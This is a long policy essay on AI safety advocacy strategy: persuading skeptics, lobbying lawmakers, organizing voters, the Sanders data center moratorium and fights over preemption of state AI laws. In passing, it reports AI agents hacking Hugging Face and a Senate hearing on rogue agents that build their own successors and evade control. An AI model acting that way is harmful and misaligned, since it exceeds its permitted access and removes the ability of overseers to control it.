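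The essay identifies a real political risk in frightening people about superintelligence, since companies do say that China will win if regulators slow them down. But the extended argument fails on the doomers' premises, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, building one first provides no defense. Grace's point about races that nobody gains by winning applies here too.

*AI Doomer Doublethink* leaves more room for persuasion than its tone suggests. It says there is no evidence that AI can improve itself without human direction, citing a group of coding agents that did a poor job of writing a C compiler, a standard type of program. But it also says there would be clear evidence if AI came closer to improving itself, which gives advocates something specific to show its author. Although it calls the doomers' story fantasy, it recommends the French Center for AI Safety and the AI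 Red Lines statement, whose list of risks includes engineered pandemics. Its author therefore already supports work against some catastrophic risks.

### Whether new systems would change skeptics' minds

A demonstration may be enough to persuade some skeptics. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman complains that many of them seem to have tried ChatGPT in 2023, seen it fail at a limerick and never looked again. Other skeptics have kept up with the technology. Brian Merchant, a prominent critic of the industry, readily accepted in a Carnegie Endowment conversation that AI can write code.

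Bender is skeptical for a different reason. She argues that a system trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle" learn meaning. Kagan-Kans notes that no improvement in performance could refute this, because it is a claim about what meaning is. He adds that most people who repeat her view do not know they have taken a side in a philosophical dispute. They think they are describing what AI can do, so a striking new model might change their minds even if it did not change Bender's.

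Advocates could ask skeptics to accept only that AI systems may behave in dangerous ways. Skeptics can agree to that without believing in machine minds, so advocates do not have to win the argument about meaning. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers does the same damage whether or not it understands what a server is. Salvaggio's own example of the Corvair supports this, since nobody had to attribute intentions to the car to want it made safer.

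Other critics object to AI for reasons that have little to do with its capability. A historian who replied to Kagan-Kans said that scholars in the humanities worry mainly about education, because students now get AI before they have learned basic skills, like being given a calculator before learning to add. Evidence that AI is very capable would only increase that worry.

In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy asks the left to change its mind less than safety advocates want it to. Bracy leads TechEquity, which heads a coalition of more than 40 labor, civil rights and consumer groups in California. She mostly agrees with Kagan-Kans, but thinks it makes no political difference whether AGI is near, because AI is already reshaping society. She worries that the left cannot tell a compelling story about a technology it has dismissed as unimportant.

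Bracy probably has a better chance of persuading progressives than a safety advocate does. She shares their aims, and she says safety groups seem to save their harshest criticism for the left. Outside advocates might achieve more by dropping that criticism than by starting their own campaign.

### Converting skeptics and allying with them

As with Newport, persuading a skeptic who already wants AI companies restrained may change little about what she does. For example, advocates could ally with her to support a law that makes companies liable for harm without persuading her first.

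Persuading skeptics matters more for measures that make sense only to people who expect very powerful AI. Independent audits appeal to people who fear biased software as well as those who fear bioweapons, but an international halt to training the most advanced systems has little appeal for anyone who thinks AI is autocomplete. Some safety advocates therefore prefer to spend their time explaining that companies are trying to build superintelligence and that nobody knows how to control it. They regard talk of present harms as a distraction from that message, and many skeptics say the same about talk of extinction.

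A proposed pause on new data centers shows how much an alliance can achieve without its members changing each other's minds, and where it is likely to break. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the pause in March 2026. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met certain conditions. Federal officials would have to approve AI products before release, to protect working families, civil rights and "the future of humanity". The laws would have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and they would need local consent and union labor.

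The bill offers something to each partner, but they prefer different versions of it. In June 2026 more than 500 organizations asked Congress for a national moratorium. Their letter, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026), is mainly about energy, water, pollution and prices, but also covers lost jobs and economic concentration. Safety advocates who support a moratorium want to limit the computing power available for training more capable systems. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) finds blue-collar and white-collar workers increasingly on opposite sides, because construction unions build the data centers. It suggests that those unions could use their position to bargain with AI companies over safety and job protection.

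The following cases are hypothetical, and the entries follow from each group's main reasons.

| Case | Environmental groups | Construction unions | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean, union-built center with local consent trains a far more powerful model | Little objection | Support | Strong objection |
| A polluting, union-built center runs only existing models | Strong objection | Support | Little objection |
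| A company trains a far more powerful model in a center it already has | No new objection | No stake | Strong objection |

The moratorium would not prevent the third case, since existing centers could keep running. Federal approval before release might not cover a model that a company used only internally. The bill also requires the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each data center, covering eleven items that include water use, noise, wages and cooling chemicals. None of them concerns the models that companies train there, which a safety advocate drafting the bill would probably have put first.

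Safety advocates have more reason than environmental groups to value the bill's export controls, which would keep AI hardware from countries without comparable laws. Companies could otherwise build abroad, which would ease the strain on American rivers and electricity bills but would not make a dangerous model any safer.

The partners would face their hardest choice if Congress offered to lift the pause in return for only some of the bill's conditions. Environmental groups might accept strict rules on power and water without any review of AI models, and safety advocates would then lose their main source of public pressure. To prevent this, the bill requires every condition to be met before the pause ends, but a later Congress could still pass a narrower law.

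### When allies use the same word for different things

Critch (2023), in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, used the term "conflationary alliance" for an alliance that rests on an ambiguous word. He argued that people mean different things by "consciousness" but can all agree that it matters, because each person values what they mean by it. *Conflationary Alliances*, the introduction to a series on the subject, suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may work the same way. If members of such an alliance clarify the word, they may discover that they disagree, but if they leave it vague, they may go on trusting each other without good reason.

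Many words in AI politics mean different things to different groups. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026), Ocasio-Cortez spoke of the "existential harm AI poses to our society". A safety advocate may take that to mean extinction, while a progressive may take it to mean the ruin of workers and democracy. Sometimes these differences become public. In September 2026, environmental groups in Michigan used concern about AI safety to call for a pause on data centers, but one of their speakers dismissed as a distraction the idea that AI will either destroy humanity or solve all its problems, according to WKAR's *Environmentalists renew call for action on data center regulations* (2026).

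The usual reply is that allies do not have to agree on everything. A safety advocate who mainly wants companies to stop building AGI can welcome anyone who wants the same, whatever their reasons. Critics respond that allies also need some confidence that their shared interest will last. They doubt, for example, that nationalists who oppose the AI industry would support a treaty with China to limit computing power.

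*Conflationary Alliances* suggests a sensible compromise in which an alliance says openly that its members may mean different things by a word and that each meaning deserves attention. Advocates can also put specific measures in writing. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of a New Orleans meeting that Bracy attended, contains more than 30 principles. It would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. It also covers monopolies, companies' legal liability and chatbots that exploit children. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, lists faith groups, conservative media voices, labor unions and progressive organizations among the declaration's backers.

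One principle requires companies to describe their systems' capabilities honestly. Both groups can support it, skeptics to stop exaggeration and safety advocates to stop companies from hiding dangerous abilities. Skeptics' support for the prohibition on superintelligence is less reliable. A skeptic who thinks superintelligence is impossible gives up nothing by signing, and may not defend the clause if a legislator offers to trade it away. Signatories also endorse only "the spirit" of the principles, so a signature does not necessarily mean support for every provision.

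### How much skeptics can change

The proposed federal moratorium also shows that this audience has limited power in Washington. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. Opponents of data centers have had more success at the state and local level. Otchere's *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (2026) reports that New York passed a statewide moratorium. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* cites Data Center Watch's count of 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. But many of these opponents may be populists rather than skeptics in the strict sense.

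A further difficulty is that Kagan-Kans himself found left-wing politicians more alert to AI than left-wing intellectuals. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who was then running for Congress, attributed this to contact with voters, who tell him they are worried about what AI can do. If politicians are already responding to voters, persuading the writers at N+1 may not change many votes. It might still change which rules progressive researchers and advocacy groups draft, which would matter more under a government that listened to them.

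### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many skeptics object to extinction warnings because they think the warnings take attention from harms AI already causes. A 2023 Nature editorial, to which *Big bang, low bar* replies, told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. If the skeptics are right, safety advocates are harming the causes of the people they hope to win over.

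*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both causal steps in one version of the charge: that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that the hype then distracts from present harms. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm, and more investment does not necessarily mean less attention to harm. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could well distract from present harms.

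*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether warnings about existential risk change what people worry about. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how large their impact would be.

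The existential headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected views of immediate harms. Figures in brackets are P-values adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. A low value means chance alone would seldom produce such a result.

| Belief about immediate harms | First measurement | Repeat in June 2024 |
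|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1–5 scale) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| They are likely within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Their impact would be large (1–10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only the fall of 0.42 points suggests distraction, and it disappeared in the larger repeat. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. Advocates can therefore discuss extinction without much fear that listeners will stop caring about bias or lost jobs.

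The experiments cannot settle the whole dispute. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas the public hears about AI for years. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding and regulators' attention. *AI Doomer Doublethink* describes a case that no rating scale would detect. Its author came across several interviews, prompted by fake sexual images from the chatbot Grok, in which the head of ControlAI, a safety group, moved the conversation to extinction.

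Extinction warnings first drew wide attention in 2023, and what institutions did that year suggests that the warnings took little attention or money away from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. However, three of the four roundtables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with subjects related to existential risk. ChatGPT was also drawing money and attention to every kind of AI work at the time, so campaigners against present harms might have gained even more without the warnings.

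Better data on attention would not end the argument, because skeptics and safety advocates disagree about what deserves attention. Whether a Senate committee should spend an hour on extinction depends on whether the danger is real. Advocates who want to convince skeptics that it is will have to argue about what AI can do. In the meantime, they can answer part of the skeptics' complaint by discussing fake images when an interviewer asks about them.

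## The case for putting neither first

Most legislators and voters are not settled optimists or skeptics. Some safety advocates would start with them rather than with people who already argue about AI. One group wants to inform lawmakers, who it believes have never heard why AI might end humanity. Another wants to organize the public, which already dislikes where AI is going but has not punished politicians for ignoring its concerns.

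If either group is right, its work should be easier than converting optimists or skeptics. Legislators with no position on superintelligence have nothing to retract, and voters who already want AI slowed need only a reason to act. In the formula above, informing lawmakers should score high on leverage and on the chance of changing minds, while organizing voters mainly affects behavior.

### Telling lawmakers what they have not heard

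The safety group ControlAI has built a lobbying campaign, the Direct Institutional Plan, on the idea that lawmakers lack information. Alfour (2026), who devised the plan, says in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most policymakers and members of the public have never heard of AGI, superintelligence, the risk of extinction or what it would take to prevent it. Most AI policy groups nevertheless act as if lawmakers knew the argument and needed persuading, so they worry about looking respectable. Before the campaign began, some experts advised ControlAI to talk about current issues instead.

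ControlAI's method is to get people's attention and then tell them about the danger. It reaches the public through advertisements and politicians through cold emails. By February 2026, after little more than a year in Britain, it had briefed over 150 lawmakers. Alfour counted 112 who supported its campaign on superintelligence, extinction risk and binding regulation. In Canada, a single ControlAI employee used the same method. A cross-party group of members of Parliament signed the campaign's statement, and a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

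These results are evidence against some experts' view that extinction was the wrong subject to raise. They are weaker evidence about lawmakers in general, because those who answer a cold email about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than their colleagues. Supporting a campaign also carries little political risk until party leaders oppose it.

By September 2026 the campaign had at least reached legislatures. Alex Sobel, a member of the British Parliament, introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed one in the United States. Ji (2026), a hostile critic, first claimed in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* that ControlAI had drafted both bills, then published a correction citing TIME, which reported that the group wrote the British bill and consulted on the American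 one.

Few legislators elsewhere have gone that far. By mid-2026, about 40 members of Congress, or 7 percent, had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. One advocate graded policymakers on a scale from unaware to champion and placed the remarks of those 40 near the bottom. Only about three members had reached the level of sponsoring serious legislation: Sanders, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed requiring tests of the most advanced systems before release. At least a third of the policymakers the advocate had met at international forums had not reached even the lowest level of awareness.

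Advocates cause part of this ignorance. The United Nations invited submissions on AI governance and received 1,534. About 7 percent raised something like loss of control, but fewer than 1 percent described AI as a threat to humanity's existence. In another consultation, about ten organizations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, wrote a joint submission that named no specific risk because they feared that officials who disagreed about one danger would stop reading. That was a reasonable guess about a particular audience, but it meant officials could not learn about any specific danger from the submission.

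Advocates who speak bluntly may lose access to the officials who write the rules. One answer is for some groups to keep their access while others say openly what both believe. A single blunt conversation would not achieve much anyway. Deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold long personal conversations on people's doorsteps, is among the best-tested methods of persuasion. In one study, ten minutes of it moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A minister's adviser with many other priorities is unlikely to change their views more than that in half an hour. Supporters of this approach therefore want several independent people to repeatedly take the same message to the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs matter most.

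Alfour's diagnosis does not fit officials who have heard the argument and rejected it. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, made some European officials take cyberattacks more seriously in 2026, but their concern went no further, and some asked whether it was all hype. Some diplomats see "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. On the American left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were burning through money, and thought legislators could use existing laws instead of panicking. An advocate who gets these replies has to argue with skeptics about AI's capabilities, which informing lawmakers was supposed to avoid.

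### The meetings of September 2026

Casar seems to fit Alfour's account well. According to Mowshowitz, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, directly convinced Casar of the extinction risk. As far as this secondhand account goes, nobody had to win him over from a rival theory of AI first.

Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In September 2026 he went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six members of Congress came through the room asking how much time they had and what they should do. Soares thought they were asking these questions for the first time, which is what Alfour would predict. But the book had been on sale for a year, and the members came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a widely read warning about extinction.

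A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on rogue AI agents. One enthusiastic observer, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought most of the senators understood why AI systems that build their own successors might become harder to control. One senator asked whether Congress should ban the practice. Most worried about falling behind China and did not talk about extinction, but all seemed to want new legislation and stricter liability for developers.

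The September events support a more modest case for informing lawmakers. Soares had the same argument before the hack, but few members wanted to hear it. The hack and the resignation gave them a reason to ask. Casar already knew the argument, so he could connect the news to a danger and a proposed law. If advocates wait for an incident before they start explaining, lawmakers may take from it only a lesson about computer security.

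### What voters believe and how much they care

Advocates who want to organize the public start from polls like those in the table. The NBC News figures from early 2026 come from Savage Minds' *AI Populism is Coming* and Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Mowshowitz reproduces figures from David Shor, a Democratic pollster, and a poll result on slowing AI that circulated without the pollster's name. Gage cites the exit poll.

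| Pollster and date | Statement or question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2024 and June 2025 | AI will affect society negatively | 34%, then 47% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Concerned that AI could cause human extinction | 43% |
| NBC News, March 2026, registered voters | AI's risks outweigh its benefits, or the reverse | 57%, against 34% |
| NBC News, early 2026 | Positive or negative impression of AI | 26% positive, 46% negative |
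| Shor, September 2026, voters | "Very" or "somewhat" likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival | 64% |
| Shor, September 2026, voters | "Very" or "somewhat" likely that AI will cause widespread job loss in five to ten years | 80% |
| Pollster not named, September 2026 | Favor slowing or stopping AI development | Nearly 8 in 10 |
| NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in my vote | 56% |

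Only the two YouGov figures in the first row show a trend, since the other questions differ. Shor's wording is also easy to agree with, because a voter can think it somewhat likely that AI *could* threaten humanity without predicting that it will. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, which Transformer cites, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Many people will agree that AI might kill everyone, but they worry more about their jobs and their children.

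AI also ranked low among political issues before September 2026. Pew left it off its February 2025 list of 24 national problems, and only about 1 percent of people named it when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. In September, Shor ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, and said its salience had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. In December, 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* still described large majorities who thought AI was advancing dangerously fast but did not yet consider it extremely important.

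A popular position can win few votes if voters don't care much about it, because each voter has only one vote to cover dozens of issues. A legislator therefore cares less about how many people agree with a policy than about how many would change their vote over it. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 voters, 700 want AI slowed, 200 do not and 100 have no opinion. The table shows what happens to a legislator who votes to slow AI if 10 percent of the opponents would vote against her because of it.

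| Situation | Votes gained | Votes lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of supporters would vote on the issue | 14 | 20 | −6 |
| Advocates persuade all 100 undecided voters | 16 | 20 | −4 |
| Advocates instead raise the 2% to 5% | 35 | 20 | +15 |

Even if advocates persuaded every undecided voter, the legislator would still be worse off for casting the vote, but it becomes worth casting if people who already agree care slightly more about the issue. This is the best argument for organizing the public before trying to persuade either optimists or skeptics.

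The exit poll suggests that salience had risen by November, but it probably overstates the gain for safety. The question combined AI with data centers, so a voter angry about electricity bills could answer yes, and voters could name several major factors. The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* offers anecdotal evidence. In it, a congressional candidate recalls planning to avoid AI for the first few months of the campaign, but voters asked about it at every event in the first week. One watermelon grower thought "rogue bots" might kill everyone. People who attend campaign events care more about politics than most, but they are the people a candidate hears from.

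### From public anger to law

A movement that talks mainly about superintelligence has so far attracted few people. A march in San Francisco in March 2026 was the largest AI safety protest in American history, according to Understanding AI, yet Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple hundred. The next month, Transformer argued in *The AI safety movement needs normies* that advocates should start from what already angers people, such as lost jobs, surveillance and chatbots that harm children.

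Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with people who have power of their own. Workers, customers and investors can pressure companies, and voters can pressure legislators. People would join because of the harms they feel, and organizers would then connect those harms to the larger complaint that a few unaccountable executives are imposing a dangerous technology on everyone. The coalition's demands would come to include rules to prevent loss of control of AI. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to the public, calls the other issues "side roads" to the same destination.

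The last step is the least certain. A worker who joins a union campaign against automation may never come to care about superintelligence, and Understanding AI notes that residents who stop a local data center may then stop campaigning. Seismic's research gives some support to the idea that people come to worry about catastrophe through subjects they already care about, but hardly anyone else has studied it systematically.

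Zohran Mamdani's former campaign manager has a more confrontational plan. Her LessWrong post *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) describes AI safety as a campaign to check corporate power, like earlier ones by labor and the populist left. She argues that any rule that greatly reduced the risk of extinction, such as a pause in developing the most advanced models, would also reduce AI companies' profits, so she expects OpenAI and Anthropic to oppose it, whatever they say about safety. She wants organizers to name the companies as opponents, use the conflict to draw public attention to the issue, turn that attention into political power, and pass a basic law, followed by decades of further ones. She thinks laws on other harms would help too, because they would also cut the companies' profits and make society more resilient.

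Her argument about profits explains why a company might resist a rule, but it does not show that the company always will. A cautious company might accept a rule that also bound its rivals. Anthropic has paid for campaigns to elect candidates who favor regulation, though those candidates may want weaker rules than themayadecline does.

She now advises the Guardrails Alliance, whose political work shows how the plan is supposed to reach legislators. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that the alliance's sister organization, Guardrails Action, warned politicians in October 2026 that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation. After the election, the alliance sent every Democratic office in Congress a memo on how to talk about AI and data centers. In *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*, the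 alliance's head, Shaunna Thomas, told Holzman that people were most hostile to data centers built specifically for AI. She took this as a sign that they objected to more than having the buildings near their homes.

Some conservatives also want to organize around local grievances. Brendan Steinhauser, who helped build the Tea Party movement, and his wife Randan are recruiting Republicans, parents and religious leaders. In an interview with Shapira, *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, they defended modest bills and data center protests as ways to build a coalition that could later win rules on superintelligence. Shapira doubted this would happen quickly enough. PauseAI instead asks for an international halt from the start. A participant in its conference wrote in *reflections on pausecon 2026* that volunteers trained in lobbying, met politicians and learned from local organizers who kept returning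 to the same representatives.

According to 80,000 Hours, public feeling can also influence lawmakers through their fear of blame, which is especially strong for a disaster they were warned about and had a clear chance to prevent. Briefing lawmakers and organizing their voters would then reinforce each other, because lawmakers who had been briefed couldn't claim ignorance when voters blamed them.

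### Would a mass movement stay useful?

In September 2025, when efforts to build a popular movement were just beginning, Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* urged safety groups and their funders to stay away from them. He thought the field already had real public support for regulation and expert credibility, and that a badly run movement could damage both.

He expected a movement's demands to go out of date. Researchers do not yet know which policies will work, and the answer keeps changing with the technology. A demand to pause at the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or to set a fixed limit on training computation would have been unworkable by 2025. Experts can switch to a better policy, but members of a popular movement often regard a change of goal as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths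 fell. AI safety organizers would struggle to prove that a new demand served the old purpose, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall.

Organizers can reply by choosing a demand simple enough to last. The campaign to abolish nuclear weapons won a Nobel Peace Prize after getting hundreds of organizations to ask for one thing. A ban on superintelligence is similarly simple, and the bill from Sanders and Casar defines the systems it forbids by their abilities instead of the computing power used to train them. This definition should stay relevant longer than the limits Leicht had in mind. But someone would still have to decide which systems qualify, and Ji complains that the bill also covers systems that people could easily modify to gain the forbidden abilities. The proposed data center moratorium, which would leave existing centers running, is closer to what Leicht feared.

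Leicht also expected easier causes to take over the movement. Few people would join because of a complicated argument about losing control of AI, so organizers would recruit through concerns about jobs and the environment and dislike of technology companies. Those causes offer clearer demands and quicker victories, and politicians could satisfy the members with rules that did little to prevent catastrophe. McCoy calls this kind of objection "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will pass an AI law anyway and that the groups that take part will shape it. Transformer adds that existential risk already ranks last among the public's concerns about AI, so it may need a coalition to get any attention.

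Leicht was partly right about this. In November 2026, voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, a success that does not by itself make any AI system safer. That month, Hauser (2026) argued in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, published in The American Prospect, that advocates who sincerely expect a catastrophe should sacrifice some of their preferred policies to prevent it. Hauser has a point, since someone who thinks extinction is likely should be willing to give up a great deal to avoid it. But the bargain makes sense only if the partners help pass rules on dangerous systems in return. The bill to ban superintelligence is the best evidence that they might, because Leicht's argument gave little reason to expect one from Sanders, who had campaigned on inequality for decades.

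His third prediction was that officials would discount public support that looked manufactured. He thought that when the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, senators believed the opposition to it was genuine. If safety groups had spent the previous months building a movement on the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have traced the calls to paid organizers and dismissed them all, including those from people who would have called anyway. Legislators treat a few thousand activists as a sign of what many more voters think, but activists recruited by a funder are a poor sign of that.

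Opponents have since made this accusation. Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) describes a wave of attacks in September 2026 that called the warnings about AI a "bought-and-paid-for" influence campaign. He says the attacks swayed several politicians and the White House, but that industry insiders and political groups were promoting them. Dossier's *The ‘Trust and Safety’ Regime Wants Its Power Back* presents the Guardrails Alliance as a vehicle for wealthy progressives who want censorship. Ji complains that the sponsors' press materials did not disclose ControlAI's part in the two bills.

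It is much less clear that the accusation has lost advocates the support Leicht wanted to protect. The Senate hearing took place during the backlash and drew concern from both parties. Politicians who repeat the accusation may have already opposed regulation, in which case it gave them an excuse without changing their position. The clearest sign of harm would be legislators dropping a safety bill after learning who paid for the campaign behind it. Organizers can weaken the accusation by disclosing their funders and their part in drafting bills before an opponent does.

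Leicht has become more willing to see advocates spend money on politics. In *The Flood* (2026), he wrote that such spending could help presidential candidates learn to talk about safety and encourage Congress to act. He still warned that money flowing through a few conspicuous groups would rouse opponents, and said that high-profile industry spending had already led some candidates to avoid the subject. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), garrison is less worried about partisan groups, because a popular cause makes the politicians who adopt it look better. He points out that Trump retreated on tariffs under intense partisan criticism because the policy was unpopular. But tariffs raised prices that voters already cared about, so the comparison works only if voters come to care as much about AI.

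As an alternative to a mass movement, Leicht recommended small organizations that speak for a particular group, such as artists worried about copyright. His model was Encode, a youth advocacy group that had made progress with laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Encode has since gone beyond that issue. In an interview with its founder, Sneha Revanur, Qureshi (2026) counts among its victories California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both regulate the most advanced AI systems. The industry targeted Encode despite its small size. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed its general counsel, who was having dinner with his wife when a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers. The story spread widely online and brought Encode more attention than it had ever had.

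## Who controls AI lobbying and policy

The case for putting optimists first depends on them having more power over AI policy than anyone else. In 2025 and 2026 they usually got the policies they wanted from the White House, but they did worse elsewhere. Congress refused to override state AI laws, voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they had the chance, and safety and populist groups outspent the tech right through AI-focused super PACs. Skeptics in the strict sense won few of these fights. State officials, populists and safety groups won most of them, often for reasons that had little to do with how capable AI will become.

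### The White House

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out more than 90 federal actions, most of them meant to help American AI companies. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, found that much of it echoed industry lobbyists' talking points and avoided subjects such as AI safety and environmental harm.

Chip exports are a clearer case of one company getting what it wanted. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China.

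Advocates who had persuaded the tech right might still have lost this argument, because Huang dealt directly with the president. Policy tightened only in November 2026, when a scandal involving Huang and a Chinese-linked customer drew attention to the exports. The Commerce Department then moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers, and both parties' House leaders supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill.

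In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to restrain themselves. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press reported it under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord partly meets safety advocates' long-standing demand for outside audits, but it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it if a company stops complying.

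Leicht describes the administration's overall policy in 2026 as erratic. He says it amounted to licensing AI models by executive order, sometimes very strictly, but that controls lapsed when politicians lost interest or when companies used their best models only internally. An advocate with access to the White House may therefore win a decision that doesn't become lasting policy.

### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

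In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it could stay in the bill under budget rules. Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, which gave AI optimists a better chance of preempting state laws than they have had since.

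Much of the opposition to the moratorium came from its backers' fellow Republicans. Forty state attorneys general, including Republicans, wrote to Congress to oppose it. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove it. They joined child safety groups, labor unions and several kinds of populists in an alliance that Leicht calls almost impossibly broad.

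Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, made the decisive move. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she did not want Congress to override it. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium with exemptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses. Critics argued that the exemptions would not work, because they did not cover state laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A day later Blackburn abandoned the compromise and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium.

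When the Senate voted on July 1, only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to strike it. The result exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption, because once the compromise had collapsed, its supporters had little reason to go on record for an unpopular measure that was about to fail. Within months, some of them were pushing for preemption again.

The alliance included safety groups, but it did not depend on anyone's view of superintelligence. Blackburn spoke up for children and musicians, and the governors wanted to keep their power to make laws. An advocate would have gained little that month by persuading a skeptic that AI was powerful or an optimist that it was dangerous, and it mattered more to keep a few Republican senators from accepting a compromise.

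### Preemption after the vote

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 2025 Republican leaders were looking for another bill to attach preemption of state AI laws to. They failed again, and on December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

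An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that could override state laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement arguing that existing federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has objected at every step that the administration has no power to override state laws.

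In June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft compromise called the Great American AI Act. The nearly 300-page draft would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. In return, the industry would have received three years of preemption of many state laws on AI development. The draft closely resembled the deal Dean Ball had proposed between safety advocates and the tech right.

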